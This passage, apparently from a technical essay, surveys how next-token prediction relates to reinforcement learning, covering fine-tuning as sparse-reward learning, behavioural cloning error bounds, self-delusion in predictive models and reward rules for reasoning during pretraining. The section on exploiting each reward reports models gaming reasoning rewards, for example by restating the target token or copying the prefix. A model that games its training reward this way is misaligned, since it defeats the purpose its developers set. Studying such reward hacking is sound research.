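Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the same derivation to supervised fine-tuning in *On the Generalization of SFT*, treating the whole response as the action. The reward is 1 if the model reproduces the recorded response exactly and 0 otherwise, and the gradient is divided by the response's probability. *GFT* (2026) gives the same derivation and calls the result a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

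This reward is sparse. If a model gives each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A model that had to sample the response to get the reward would never get it in practice.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues argue that the weight limits how well fine-tuned models handle new problems. In their account, it becomes too large when the recorded response is unlikely, which makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit rare examples. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the model's probability for that token, and treats this probability as a constant when computing the gradient. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions and measured average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of test problems.

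| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

The gains are large, but the explanation is less convincing. The huge weight appears only when the loss is rewritten as an average over the model's own samples, where it makes up for how rarely the model would produce the recorded response. Ordinary fine-tuning takes the response from the dataset, and the gradient on the true token's logit never exceeds 1 in size. The large gains also came only from applying the new weights token by token. Weighting each response by its full probability, as the derivation suggests, left Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a score of 15.75, slightly below where it started,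 because the weights were so small that the model learned almost nothing.

For a single token, the new gradient is π(x) ∇ ln π(x), which is the gradient of the plain 0-or-1 reward. Dynamic Fine-Tuning therefore replaces a proper scoring rule with an improper one, and on the quiz file it would teach the model to answer "Canberra" every time. This can help if the model already knows roughly what a good solution looks like and the unlikely tokens are mostly matters of wording, but it is a drawback when those tokens contain new information. On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions from real users, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.14%.

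Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, examined this pattern across 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. They compared the usual loss, −ln p, with −p, which they describe as essentially equivalent to Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The better choice depended on how much the model already knew about the task, which they estimated from the average probability it gave to the tokens of the training answers:

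- In mathematics, where this average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, −p raised that model's test accuracy to 36.51%, compared with 22.67% for the usual loss.
- In medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, the two losses gave nearly the same results.
- In puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, where the average was about 0.01, the usual loss was better.

They also tried keeping the usual loss but ignoring every token with a probability below 0.2. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B then reached 38.16% accuracy, higher than with −p. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving unlikely tokens less influence, which can be explained without reinforcement learning. Using synthetic data, *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that Dynamic Fine-Tuning had a smaller generalisation gap than ordinary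 fine-tuning but a limited ability to fit highly complex data.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use an inequality to connect supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They start with responses from a reference source, such as people or an earlier model, and suppose that a person or program has kept only the successful ones. This filter supplies a fixed reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure.

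Let u be the probability of a response under the current model divided by its probability under the reference source. The current model's expected reward equals the average of u times the reward, taken over responses from the reference source. Since u is at least 1 + ln u, replacing u with 1 + ln u gives a lower bound on the expected reward. Apart from constants, this bound is the log-probability of the successful responses, which fine-tuning on them maximises.

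The two sides are equal at u = 1, where training begins. The bound is 1.69 at u = 2 and 3.30 at u = 10, so it loosens as the model moves away from the reference source. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving more weight to responses that have become more likely during training, while limiting the weights so they don't become extreme. They report that their method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The AIME score corresponds to 20 of 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than 3 percentage points.

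This argument depends on the filtering. If every possible text counts as a success, whether or not it is in the corpus, every policy has an expected reward of 1. Maximising the log-probability of the corpus then raises a lower bound on a quantity that cannot change. For curated data, the connection to reinforcement learning is informative because the curator has decided which outputs count as failures.

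### Why reinforcement learning helps after next-token prediction

Reinforcement learning adds a lot to a model that has already learned from a corpus, even though the two kinds of training have such similar formulas. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies why, using a problem simple enough to analyse exactly.

The model receives a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. Guessing is right half the time, and changing any one number changes the sign of the product. Researchers believe that a neural network trained only on questions and answers needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with d. Parity is much easier to learn from examples that show the running product after each number, because each step is one multiplication.

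A fraction p of the training examples are long and include all the running products, and the rest give only the final answer. The cross-entropy loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model learns to copy this mixture. It writes a long, correct answer with probability p, and otherwise a short answer that is no better than a coin flip. Sampling from the model's probabilities therefore gives an accuracy of (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 0.25.

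Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, accuracy is only about 50% if p is below one third. The first running product is the first number. Every long answer begins with it, and so do half of the short ones by chance. After this token, the answer continues with probability 2p/(1 + p) and ends with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). For p = 0.25 these are 0.4 and 0.6, so greedy decoding stops after one token. Continuing is more probable than ending when p is above one third.

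In STaR, one of the three reinforcement learning algorithms in the study, the model writes its own answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. In this example, all the long answers survive but only half of the short ones do, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer and raises the share of long answers from p to 2p/(1 + p). Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises the share to 0.4, which is enough. Starting from 0.05, it takes four rounds, with shares of 0.10, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.46.

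Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model made of linear predictors. Their first theorem, on pretraining, proves that the model copies the mixture and that the threshold is one third. The second shows that with STaR and a reward for a fully correct answer, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The total amount of training stays manageable as d increases, as long as long examples don't become exponentially rare.

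The researchers then tested transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. With 50 numbers and p = 0.25, models trained with next-token prediction stayed at chance accuracy under greedy decoding after about ten million training sequences. After switching to reinforcement learning, the models reached 100% accuracy within a small number of further sequences, and their answers grew from one step to fifty. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes failed because the model had not yet learned the long method well enough.

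Multiplication gave similar results. For some mixtures, accuracy under greedy decoding rose from about 0% to 100% after the switch to reinforcement learning. In the hardest case, with seven-digit numbers and long examples making up a tenth of the data, none of three runs learned the long method during pretraining, so reinforcement learning couldn't strengthen it. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example, but reinforcement learning quickly raised it to the same level. The model then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples, which the parity theory doesn't explain.

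STaR uses the same next-token prediction loss in both stages, but in the second stage the model generates the training text and a checking program filters it. Someone who could pick out the long examples in advance could get much the same result without reinforcement learning, since in the parity experiments next-token prediction alone succeeded when three quarters of the examples were long. The reward reinforces the method that works without anyone having to label it. The 0-or-1 reward was a poor choice for calibrated probabilities because it led the model to always answer "Canberra", but that behaviour is useful here because the aim is to stop copying the mixture and always use the better method.

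*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) offers a different explanation, based on training from human preferences. For some problems, it's easier to learn to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Learning the recogniser first narrows the search to policies it rates highly, so training needs less data. Both explanations depend on judging the model's outputs, which training with cross-entropy loss on a corpus doesn't involve.

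### What the equivalence establishes

The equality between the two gradients is exact and holds at every position in a corpus. A next-token prediction update can therefore be written as a policy-gradient update, but the equality doesn't identify a reward that the model is learning to maximise. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) find another reward in the same fine-tuning loss. They prove that fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Their reward scores each token separately, and further training on it made the model better at following instructions. It differs from both the 1/π(x) reward and Qin and Springenberg's success-or-failure reward, so the loss alone doesn't determine which reward is the real one.

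Next-token prediction is therefore reinforcement learning in a limited sense. If the action is the whole probability distribution, the environment lasts one step, has a fixed reward, and requires no exploration. If the action is a single token, the update has the form of a reinforcement learning update, but no fixed reward for tokens would produce it. In both cases, the model's action does not affect which prefix it receives next.

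## Must the model's outputs change what it sees next?

Suppose a pretraining passage contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland." After "is", the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.1. The training program computes the loss on "Canberra" and moves to the next position, where the prefix is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", even though the model gave "Sydney" a higher probability. Researchers call this use of recorded prefixes teacher forcing. It is efficient because all the prefixes are available in advance, so the program can compute the losses for a whole passage at once.

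When the same model writes text, its own tokens become part of what it sees next. If the software picks "Sydney", the model may soon have to continue from "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies". "Inland" would be false of Sydney, and "on the coast" would be true but would make the original mistake more convincing. Pretraining trained the model on prefixes that people wrote, but in use it also has to continue prefixes that contain its own mistakes.

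In *Simulators*, an Alignment Forum essay about GPT models, the pseudonymous writer Janus notes that a GPT model never generates text or otherwise influences its prompts during training, so it has no direct incentive to control them. Its outputs affect what it sees next only if people later choose to sample tokens and append them to the prompt. Janus gives the example of an ambitious villain whose overconfidence leads to a fatal oversight. A system rewarded for the villain's success would try to make the villain's plan work, but a good predictor may write the oversight into the story because stories often go that way. Janus therefore distinguishes the policy from the characters in its text. The same model that writes a villain with one goal would just as readily write a detective with the opposite goal.

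Text from a trained model can enter a later model's training corpus, but within a single training run, next-token prediction is at most a one-step environment. People disagree about whether one step is enough to count as an environment.

### Sutton's objection

In a September 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook that describes the loop between agent and environment, what people miss when they think about AI in terms of language models. Sutton replied that these models learn from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". He wants machines to learn from experience instead, by doing things, seeing what happens and learning from the result.

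Sutton argues that nothing in pretraining defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a learner can test any advice from people. He doesn't accept that pretraining gives a model prior knowledge for later learning, because prior knowledge has to be a first guess about something the learner can check. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was the goal, Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

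Patel also pointed out that a model in training predicts a token and then adjusts if it was wrong, which looks like learning from surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should output, not what the world will do in response. A deployed model can describe how a user might reply, but an unexpected reply doesn't change the model. Normal use also doesn't provide the correct next token, which the model learned from in training.

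Sutton's lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, define experience as the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary interaction with the world. By this definition, reinforcement learning and predictive learning involve experience, while supervised learning uses special training data instead. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's introduction to a talk by Sutton at its conference, links the same idea to "Welcome to the Era of Experience", his paper with David Silver. The paper describes a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations.

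Patel defended pretraining as a starting point because a model that has learned from human text gets some answers right, and rewards can then improve it. This happened in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, where reinforcement learning worked once the model had picked up the long method from its training text. Patel also compared a model early in training to a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong, and called this "very short-horizon RL". He cited the models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as systems with a goal. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

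Sutton's argument about influence and goals is too strong. Contextual bandits and next-token prediction both have better and worse policies, even though no action affects the next situation. The argument about consequences is harder to answer. A corpus shows what somebody wrote after each prefix, but not what would have happened if they had written something else.

A corpus contains many records of other people's actions and their results. In the transcript of a support call, one speaker suggests restarting the router and the other says that it worked. A model trained to predict the second line is learning to predict a consequence, and the transcript records what happened. Here the training resembles the predictive learning on Sutton's slides, because the predicted token is an observation. But when the model later acts as the support worker, it makes the suggestion itself, and pretraining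 never scored the other suggestions it might make.

### Writers as experts

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that receive recordings of an expert's situations and actions but no rewards. The aim is for the learner to do nearly as well as the expert on a reward it never sees. Behavioural cloning trains the learner to predict the expert's next action, and with the logarithmic loss it is the same method as language-model pretraining. In pretraining, the experts are the people who wrote the corpus. They acted in environments that responded to them, and the model learns from the record of what they wrote. On this view, the goals involved in pretraining are the many different goals of the writers.

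How well a language model fits the description of an agent depends on where its environment begins. If the environment is only a page, which records every word and never reacts, then anything can count as an agent whose goal is to produce exactly the output it produced, even a die rolled a hundred times. Calling the writer an agent therefore adds no information beyond the text itself.

The environment could also be defined to include everything the writer dealt with, such as a reader who might object or an experiment that might fail. That environment responds to the writer, whose choices then make sense as attempts to achieve something. However, the corpus preserves only part of what the writer saw.

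### Small errors over many steps

A learner that copies an expert well in the expert's own situations can still do badly when it acts by itself. For example, suppose an expert earns all 100 points in a task with 100 steps, each worth up to 1 point. In situations from the expert's runs, the learner picks the wrong action 1% of the time, so it has a 36.6% chance of finishing without a mistake. If its first mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it earns nothing from that step on, its expected loss is 37.2 points.

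Let ε be the learner's error rate in the expert's situations and H the number of steps. The classic bound, which Foster and colleagues credit to Ross and Bagnell (2010), is

expected loss ≤ εH²

if we ignore constant factors. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this gives 100 points, so the bound allows the learner to lose everything. Ross and Bagnell also showed that the bound can't be improved in general, even for tasks with only three situations. The quadratic growth comes from the change of situations, since the error rate tells us nothing about what the learner does after leaving the expert's path.

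DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, lets the learner act during training and asks the expert what to do in each situation that the learner reaches. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The bound is then

expected loss ≤ μεH

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. If μ is 1, the bound is 1 point for the same 1% error rate over 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps doubles this bound but quadruples the other one. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, μ may be as large as 100, and DAgger's bound also rises to 100 points.

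For text, it isn't obvious how much harm one wrong token does. Because a language model can only append tokens, Swamy and colleagues doubt that learning to recover from mistakes explains the benefits of reinforcement learning, unless the model has some way to backtrack. But a model can write that it has made a mistake and start again, as in Patel's example of a model that abandons its first approach to a maths problem and tries another. How much the mistake matters depends on the scoring. A mistake corrected in the middle of a long solution may not lower the score, while a wrong final answer ends the episode.

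### When the logarithmic loss avoids the problem

Foster and colleagues show that behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic growth. They look at the probability that the learner would differ from the expert at least once in an episode. Call this probability ρ, and let R be the largest possible total reward. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, then

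expected loss ≤ Rρ

because an episode with no difference costs nothing. If ρ is 1%, the learner loses at most 1 of its 100 points, even though no expert ever corrected it. An error rate of 1% at every step is much worse. If the errors are independent, the learner then differs from the expert in about 63% of episodes.

The logarithmic loss keeps ρ small because the losses on successive actions add up to the loss on the whole episode. Minimising their sum therefore fits the probabilities of complete episodes. Let n be the number of recorded episodes and N the number of policies from which the learner chooses. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

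expected loss ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n

For a million policies, 10,000 recordings and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4% of R, whether an episode has 100 steps or 1,000. If each step can bring a reward of 1, R equals H, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the only reward is a score between 0 and 1 at the end, the bound doesn't depend on the number of steps.

This requires that N doesn't grow with episode length and that the set of policies includes the expert's. The first condition is reasonable when the same parameters choose every action, as in a transformer. A learner with a separate rule for each step has far more possible policies, and the quadratic growth returns. Foster and colleagues prove that, for policies that share parameters across steps, no method of asking the expert during training can improve on the bound for every set of policies.

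Human writers are less predictable than the expert in this theorem. For an expert who chooses at random, the loss shrinks only with the square root of n, and it depends on how much the random choices affect the outcome. A random choice between "Canberra" and "Sydney" in an exam matters, unlike one between two synonyms. In the worst case, with a reward at every step, the number of recordings needed grows with H² again, even with access to the expert. If the whole text gets a single bounded score, its length still makes no difference.

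Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training copies of neural-network experts. In a walking simulation and the Atari game Beamrider, longer episodes did not significantly increase the loss when the researchers scaled the rewards to the same total. In the task closest to language, where the model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, the loss increased with length. The researchers think this happened because the expert itself needed a more complex network for longer sequences. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed the condition that the learner can represent the expert, but nobody can guarantee that a language model can represent the writers of a web corpus.

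Access to an expert can still help for other reasons, even when there are only two steps. Foster and colleagues construct tasks where the expert's first action is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must master the hard first action. If it can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, it can learn the correction instead.

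### The model's own words as evidence

These guarantees also assume that the learner sees everything the expert acts on. Writers often know things that the preceding text doesn't reveal, and this causes a different problem when a model continues its own text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem auto-suggestive delusion, following a 2021 paper by Ortega and colleagues.

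They give the example of a question about a research paper whose author the model doesn't know. Suppose the model gives "Maxwell" a probability of 0.6 and "Jones" 0.4. In the corpus, people who name an author usually know who it is, so the name is good evidence about the true author. If the model picks "Maxwell", it then sees a text that names Maxwell and continues as though a knowledgeable person had written it. It now treats its guess as nearly certain, although it has learned nothing new. Predicting the corpus better doesn't solve this, because in the corpus the inference from the name to the author is correct.

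*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) states a rule that would prevent it. An agent that considers several explanations of the world should change the weight it gives each one only in response to observations, not its own actions. After writing "Maxwell", the agent would still give Maxwell a probability of 0.6. If it then searched a library catalogue and found Jones, that result would be an observation and would settle the matter.

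Ortega also offers a different answer to Sutton. He argues that purposeful behaviour can come from imitation, with rewards as one kind of observation alongside demonstrations, language and tool output. His agent averages over all computable explanations of an interaction. In some places it observes how a text continues, and in others it has to write the continuation itself. He proves that the total divergence between the agent's actions and what the world would have produced in its place is finite, so large deviations happen only finitely often. The proof applies to an ideal agent that nobody could train. Ortega and Sutton both describe agents that learn from how the world responds to their actions, but they disagree about whether reward has to define the purpose.

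Douglas and colleagues tested a more practical remedy, training the model on its own actions and their real results. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the other five changed at random. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code. A small transformer could learn the ten fixed digits and that experts succeed without retrying, but it had no way to know the five random ones.

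The researchers measured the model's delusion, meaning how far its predicted probability that the lock would open was from the true probability. Delusion was 1.39 after training on the experts' games and fell to 0.18 after further training on the model's own games, labelled with their actual results. The success rate at finding the code barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had mainly learned that its own guesses were often wrong. The expert recordings were still very useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

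A model can also misjudge a move because it predicts the later moves as if someone else were making them. In another game from the same paper, the player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, a first choice of hearts wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Suppose the corpus contains only games by people who choose at random. In one eighth of the games the player wins with three diamonds, and in one quarter the player wins after starting with hearts. So if someone tells the model that the game ends in a win and lets it predict the moves, it starts with hearts two thirds of the time.

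This is a correct prediction about the random players but poor play. The same model would always choose diamonds again after a first diamond, because it knows that the game ends in a win. Starting with diamonds would therefore be safe for the model, although it was risky for the people in the corpus. If the model plays and then trains on its own winning games, its play improves:

| Training | Probability of starting with diamonds | Chance of winning |
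|---|---|---|
| On the random players' games | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After one round on its own wins | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After three rounds | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to optimal play in any task with a finite number of steps, situations and actions, provided that the first policy gives every action some probability. They also tried it on noughts and crosses, starting with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. The opponent moved at random, and a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. When told that it would win, the model averaged 0.71 going first. Two rounds of training on 10,000 of its own games raised the average to 0.83. Both games are toy examples, and they left tests on full-scale language models for later work.

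### Four combinations of situations and feedback

Training methods differ both in who produces the situations and in how much the learner finds out about outputs it didn't try. These differences are independent of each other, which gives four combinations:

| | Feedback on all possible outputs | Feedback only on outputs tried |
|---|---|---|
| **Situations from a corpus** | next-token prediction | offline reinforcement learning on logged rewards |
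| **Situations from the model** | on-policy distillation | reinforcement learning with a grader |

In next-token prediction, the recorded token determines the score of every possible prediction.

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains on a log of situations, actions and rewards and can't try anything new. For example, a company might have a million old chatbot replies with customers' ratings, but the log doesn't show how a customer would have rated a different reply. The Decision Transformer method trains a model to predict each logged action from the situation and the reward that followed, and people then use it to generate actions that go with a high reward. The noughts-and-crosses model used this method at first, then moved to the lower row of the table when it began to train on its own games.

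In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position in the answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the teacher can show how to continue from there, perhaps with a correction. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the teacher supplies 50 million probabilities. However, the teacher may be unreliable on prefixes that it would rarely have written itself. DAgger belongs in the same part of the table, with the expert as the teacher.

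The second training stage in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is an example of reinforcement learning with a grader. The model receives a maths problem and writes its reasoning and answer. A checking program then scores the whole attempt as 1 or 0.

If the whole answer counts as one action, this maths task is also a one-step environment. It still differs from pretraining, because the model has to continue from its own reasoning and the score depends on the answer it reaches.

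### What the model's own text adds

Moving from the upper row of the table to the lower one often changes several things at once, including the amount of training and the source of the scores. Swamy and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the model's own text. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries that people prefer. Their algorithm, DPO, takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

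The offline version used recorded pairs of summaries that people had compared. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest formed a new pair. The reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the offline version. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers reduced the number of human comparisons.

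This is puzzling because the new summaries came with no new human judgements, so the reward model could only apply what it had learned from the original comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two versions should reach the same policy under ideal conditions, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. They also checked whether the online version simply benefited from more training examples, but nearly tripling the number of prompts for which the model wrote summaries barely improved the win rate.

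The advantage almost disappeared when the summaries were two words long, and the online version gained only about 1 percentage point. Swamy and colleagues chose this task because it is close to a contextual bandit, which requires no planning. But the advantage also disappeared for summaries of normal length when the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that appear in the same order in a summary and in one that a person wrote. To judge summaries by this score, a model would need the person's summary, which it could then simply copy.

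Episode length therefore can't be the whole explanation. The results fit the researchers' view that training on the model's own text helps when good answers are easier to recognise than to write. They expect a larger advantage on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, but they didn't test this.

In these experiments, all the feedback on the model's own text came from the learned reward model. A program that checks answers against a key, or a website that reacts to a click, can return information that the training text doesn't contain. The model's own attempts then have a further benefit, because they determine which new information it gets.

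## How has pretraining text been given explicit rewards?

In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts each token immediately. Since 2025, several research groups have kept the same corpus but let the model read a prefix of the text and write some reasoning before it predicts what comes next. The reasoning receives a reward based on how well the model, or a second model, predicts the true continuation.

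Given the prefix "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies", the model might write that Canberra is far from the coast and then predict "inland". The corpus contains the word "inland" but no reasoning to imitate, so the model has to explore, trying different lines of reasoning and learning which ones get more reward. This is still a one-step environment if the whole response counts as one action, because the next prefix comes from the corpus.

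### Four reward rules

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule. Its method, RPT, gives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the text exactly and 0 otherwise. The prediction can be several tokens long, but it must end where a token of the true text ends. Without this condition, the model could often succeed by answering with a single space, because many tokens begin with one. A longer match earns no more than a one-token match, so predicting a single token is safest.

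NVIDIA's method, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe, rewards the reasoning for making the true token more probable:

reward = ln p(true token | prefix, reasoning) − ln p̄(true token | prefix)

Here p is the current model, and p̄ is a slowly updated average of its recent versions and predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Training adjusts only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens and does not use the ordinary next-token loss.

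*BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model, fixed during training, as a scorer. The scorer reads the first model's reasoning but not the prefix. The reward is the probability the scorer gives the true next token, so the reasoning has to contain everything in the prefix that matters for the prediction.

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) has the model predict a whole sentence. A judge, also a language model, gives 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the true continuation and 0 if not. In some tasks the model fills a gap and can also see the sentence after the gap. The researchers first required the prediction to match exactly one sentence, but this worked badly because some sentences held a single formula and others the solution to a whole subproblem, and the model often wrote several sentences'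 worth at once. Accepting a match with the beginning of the continuation, whatever its length, gave a steadier reward signal and better results in mathematics.

| Method | Text | Starting models | Attempts per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPT | 4,428 competition maths problems with solutions | one 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason | 8 |
| RLP | research papers, textbooks, web pages and reasoning datasets | base models with 1.7, 12 and 14 billion parameters | 16 |
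| BOW | about 45,000 positions in narrative prose | instruction-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | 5 |
| Tencent's method | encyclopedia articles, research papers, online conversations and maths questions | base models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on instructions | 8 |

In RPT and BOW, rewards are fixed, meaning that the same response to the same prefix earns the same reward throughout training. This is also true of Tencent's method as long as the judge stays the same. In RLP, the model in training supplies the probability p, so the reward for a given piece of reasoning changes as the model changes. The reward 1/π(x), which reproduces the cross-entropy loss, also changes with the model.

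Two methods from 2026 build on these. *Self-Improving Training &amp; Thinking* first fine-tunes a model on pretraining text with reasoning inserted, then uses a judge to compare the model's continuation with the original text. *LoopRPT* adapts RPT to looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. This adds computation without adding text.

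### One sentence under two rewards

As an invented example, suppose the prefix about Canberra continues in the corpus with "inland" 70% of the time and "between" (Sydney and Melbourne) 30% of the time. Without reasoning, the model gives "inland" a probability of 0.5 and "between" 0.3. It then tries two pieces of reasoning. In the decisive one, it concludes that the next word must be "inland". In the cautious one, it concludes that the sentence will describe a location and could continue with either word. The RPT reward is the chance that one token sampled from the model exactly matches the next token in the corpus.

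| | Decisive reasoning | Cautious reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "inland" | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Probability of "between" | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| RPT reward, average over both continuations | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| RLP reward if "inland" follows | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| RLP reward if "between" follows | −3.40 | +0.10 |
| RLP reward, average over both continuations | −0.56 | +0.21 |

RPT favours the decisive reasoning, and RLP favours the cautious reasoning. The decisive reasoning does better under both rewards when "inland" is the next word, but RLP penalises it heavily when "between" is the next word. The reward for correct guesses and the logarithmic loss differed in the same way on the quiz file.

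BOW's reward is a plain probability, so if the scorer gave the probabilities in the table, the averages would be the same as RPT's. Yet Shen and colleagues designed BOW to prevent this kind of overcommitment. In their example, Mary works in a hospital and interacts with patients and other medical staff. The text says she is a nurse, but she could also be a doctor, and they want the reasoning to leave both possibilities open. During training, the model sometimes just restated its top answer in slightly longer prose, so a second version of BOW adds a penalty. It subtracts 0.1 times the total difference between the scorer's probabilities given the reasoning and its probabilities given the prefix.

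In the Canberra example, suppose the scorer's probabilities after reading the prefix are 0.5 and 0.3, with 0.2 for all other tokens combined. The penalty is then 0.09 for the decisive reasoning and 0.04 for the cautious reasoning. This narrows the gap in reward from 0.12 to about 0.07, but the decisive reasoning still scores higher. In practice, BOW also flattens the scorer's probabilities before computing the reward, which reduces the advantage of extreme confidence.

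### How a model could exploit each reward

With RPT, the model can earn the reward without using its reasoning. Shen and colleagues prove that if the prediction depends only on the prefix, the reward no longer trains the reasoning in any particular direction, although the predictions can keep improving.

A related problem affects any scorer that is given both the prefix and the reasoning, as in RLP. The model writes its reasoning from the prefix, without access to the next token, so the reasoning contains no new evidence about the corpus. If the scorer were a perfect predictor, the reasoning would not change its predictions, and all reasoning would earn the same reward. Real models can still benefit from writing out intermediate steps, as they did in the parity task.

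In RLP, the comparison with predictions made without reasoning affects training less than the reward formula suggests. The training program samples 16 attempts from the same prefix and compares each reward with the group's average. The term for predictions without reasoning, ln p̄, is the same for all 16 attempts, so it cancels out. Hatamizadeh and colleagues illustrate the update with four rewards, −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, whose average is −0.55. The last attempt becomes more likely because its reward is above average, even though its reasoning made the prediction worse.

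RLP therefore reinforces whichever reasoning gives the true token the highest probability, even when the model would have predicted better without reasoning. The cancellation also means the model can't gain anything by getting worse at predicting without reasoning. The researchers tried four speeds for updating p̄ and got average benchmark scores between 38.82% and 39.54%. If the p̄ term cancels, these differences are probably noise, and smaller gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

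Reasoning can also just name the expected token. Dong and colleagues report this for Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method that rewarded reasoning for helping the next prediction. Models tended to repeat the target token in their reasoning, which could harm them. The logarithm in RLP limits this strategy where the text is ambiguous, because it penalizes wrong guesses heavily. In BOW, the model could copy the prefix into its reasoning. The scorer would then predict about as well as it does from the prefix, and the penalty would be close to zero. The model is instructed to describe the plausible next words, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

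Tencent's method depends on the judge to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the model can get rewarded for vague wording if the judge is too lenient. A short, safe opening also gets the same reward as a detailed prediction.

Shen and colleagues tested for overcommitment with SharedRef, a set of questions with ambiguous references. They trained the same Qwen model with BOW and with their own simplified versions of the RPT and RLP rewards. The original model handled 36% of the questions correctly, and BOW with the penalty raised this to 79%. The RLP-style reward lowered it to 15%, which fits their criticism. But the RPT-style reward raised it to 56%, although the table above suggests that it should encourage overcommitment more than the RLP-style reward. On a Llama model, BOW with the penalty raised the score from 14% to 29%, while the RPT-style and RLP-style rewards each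 changed it by no more than 2 percentage points.

### How large are the gains?

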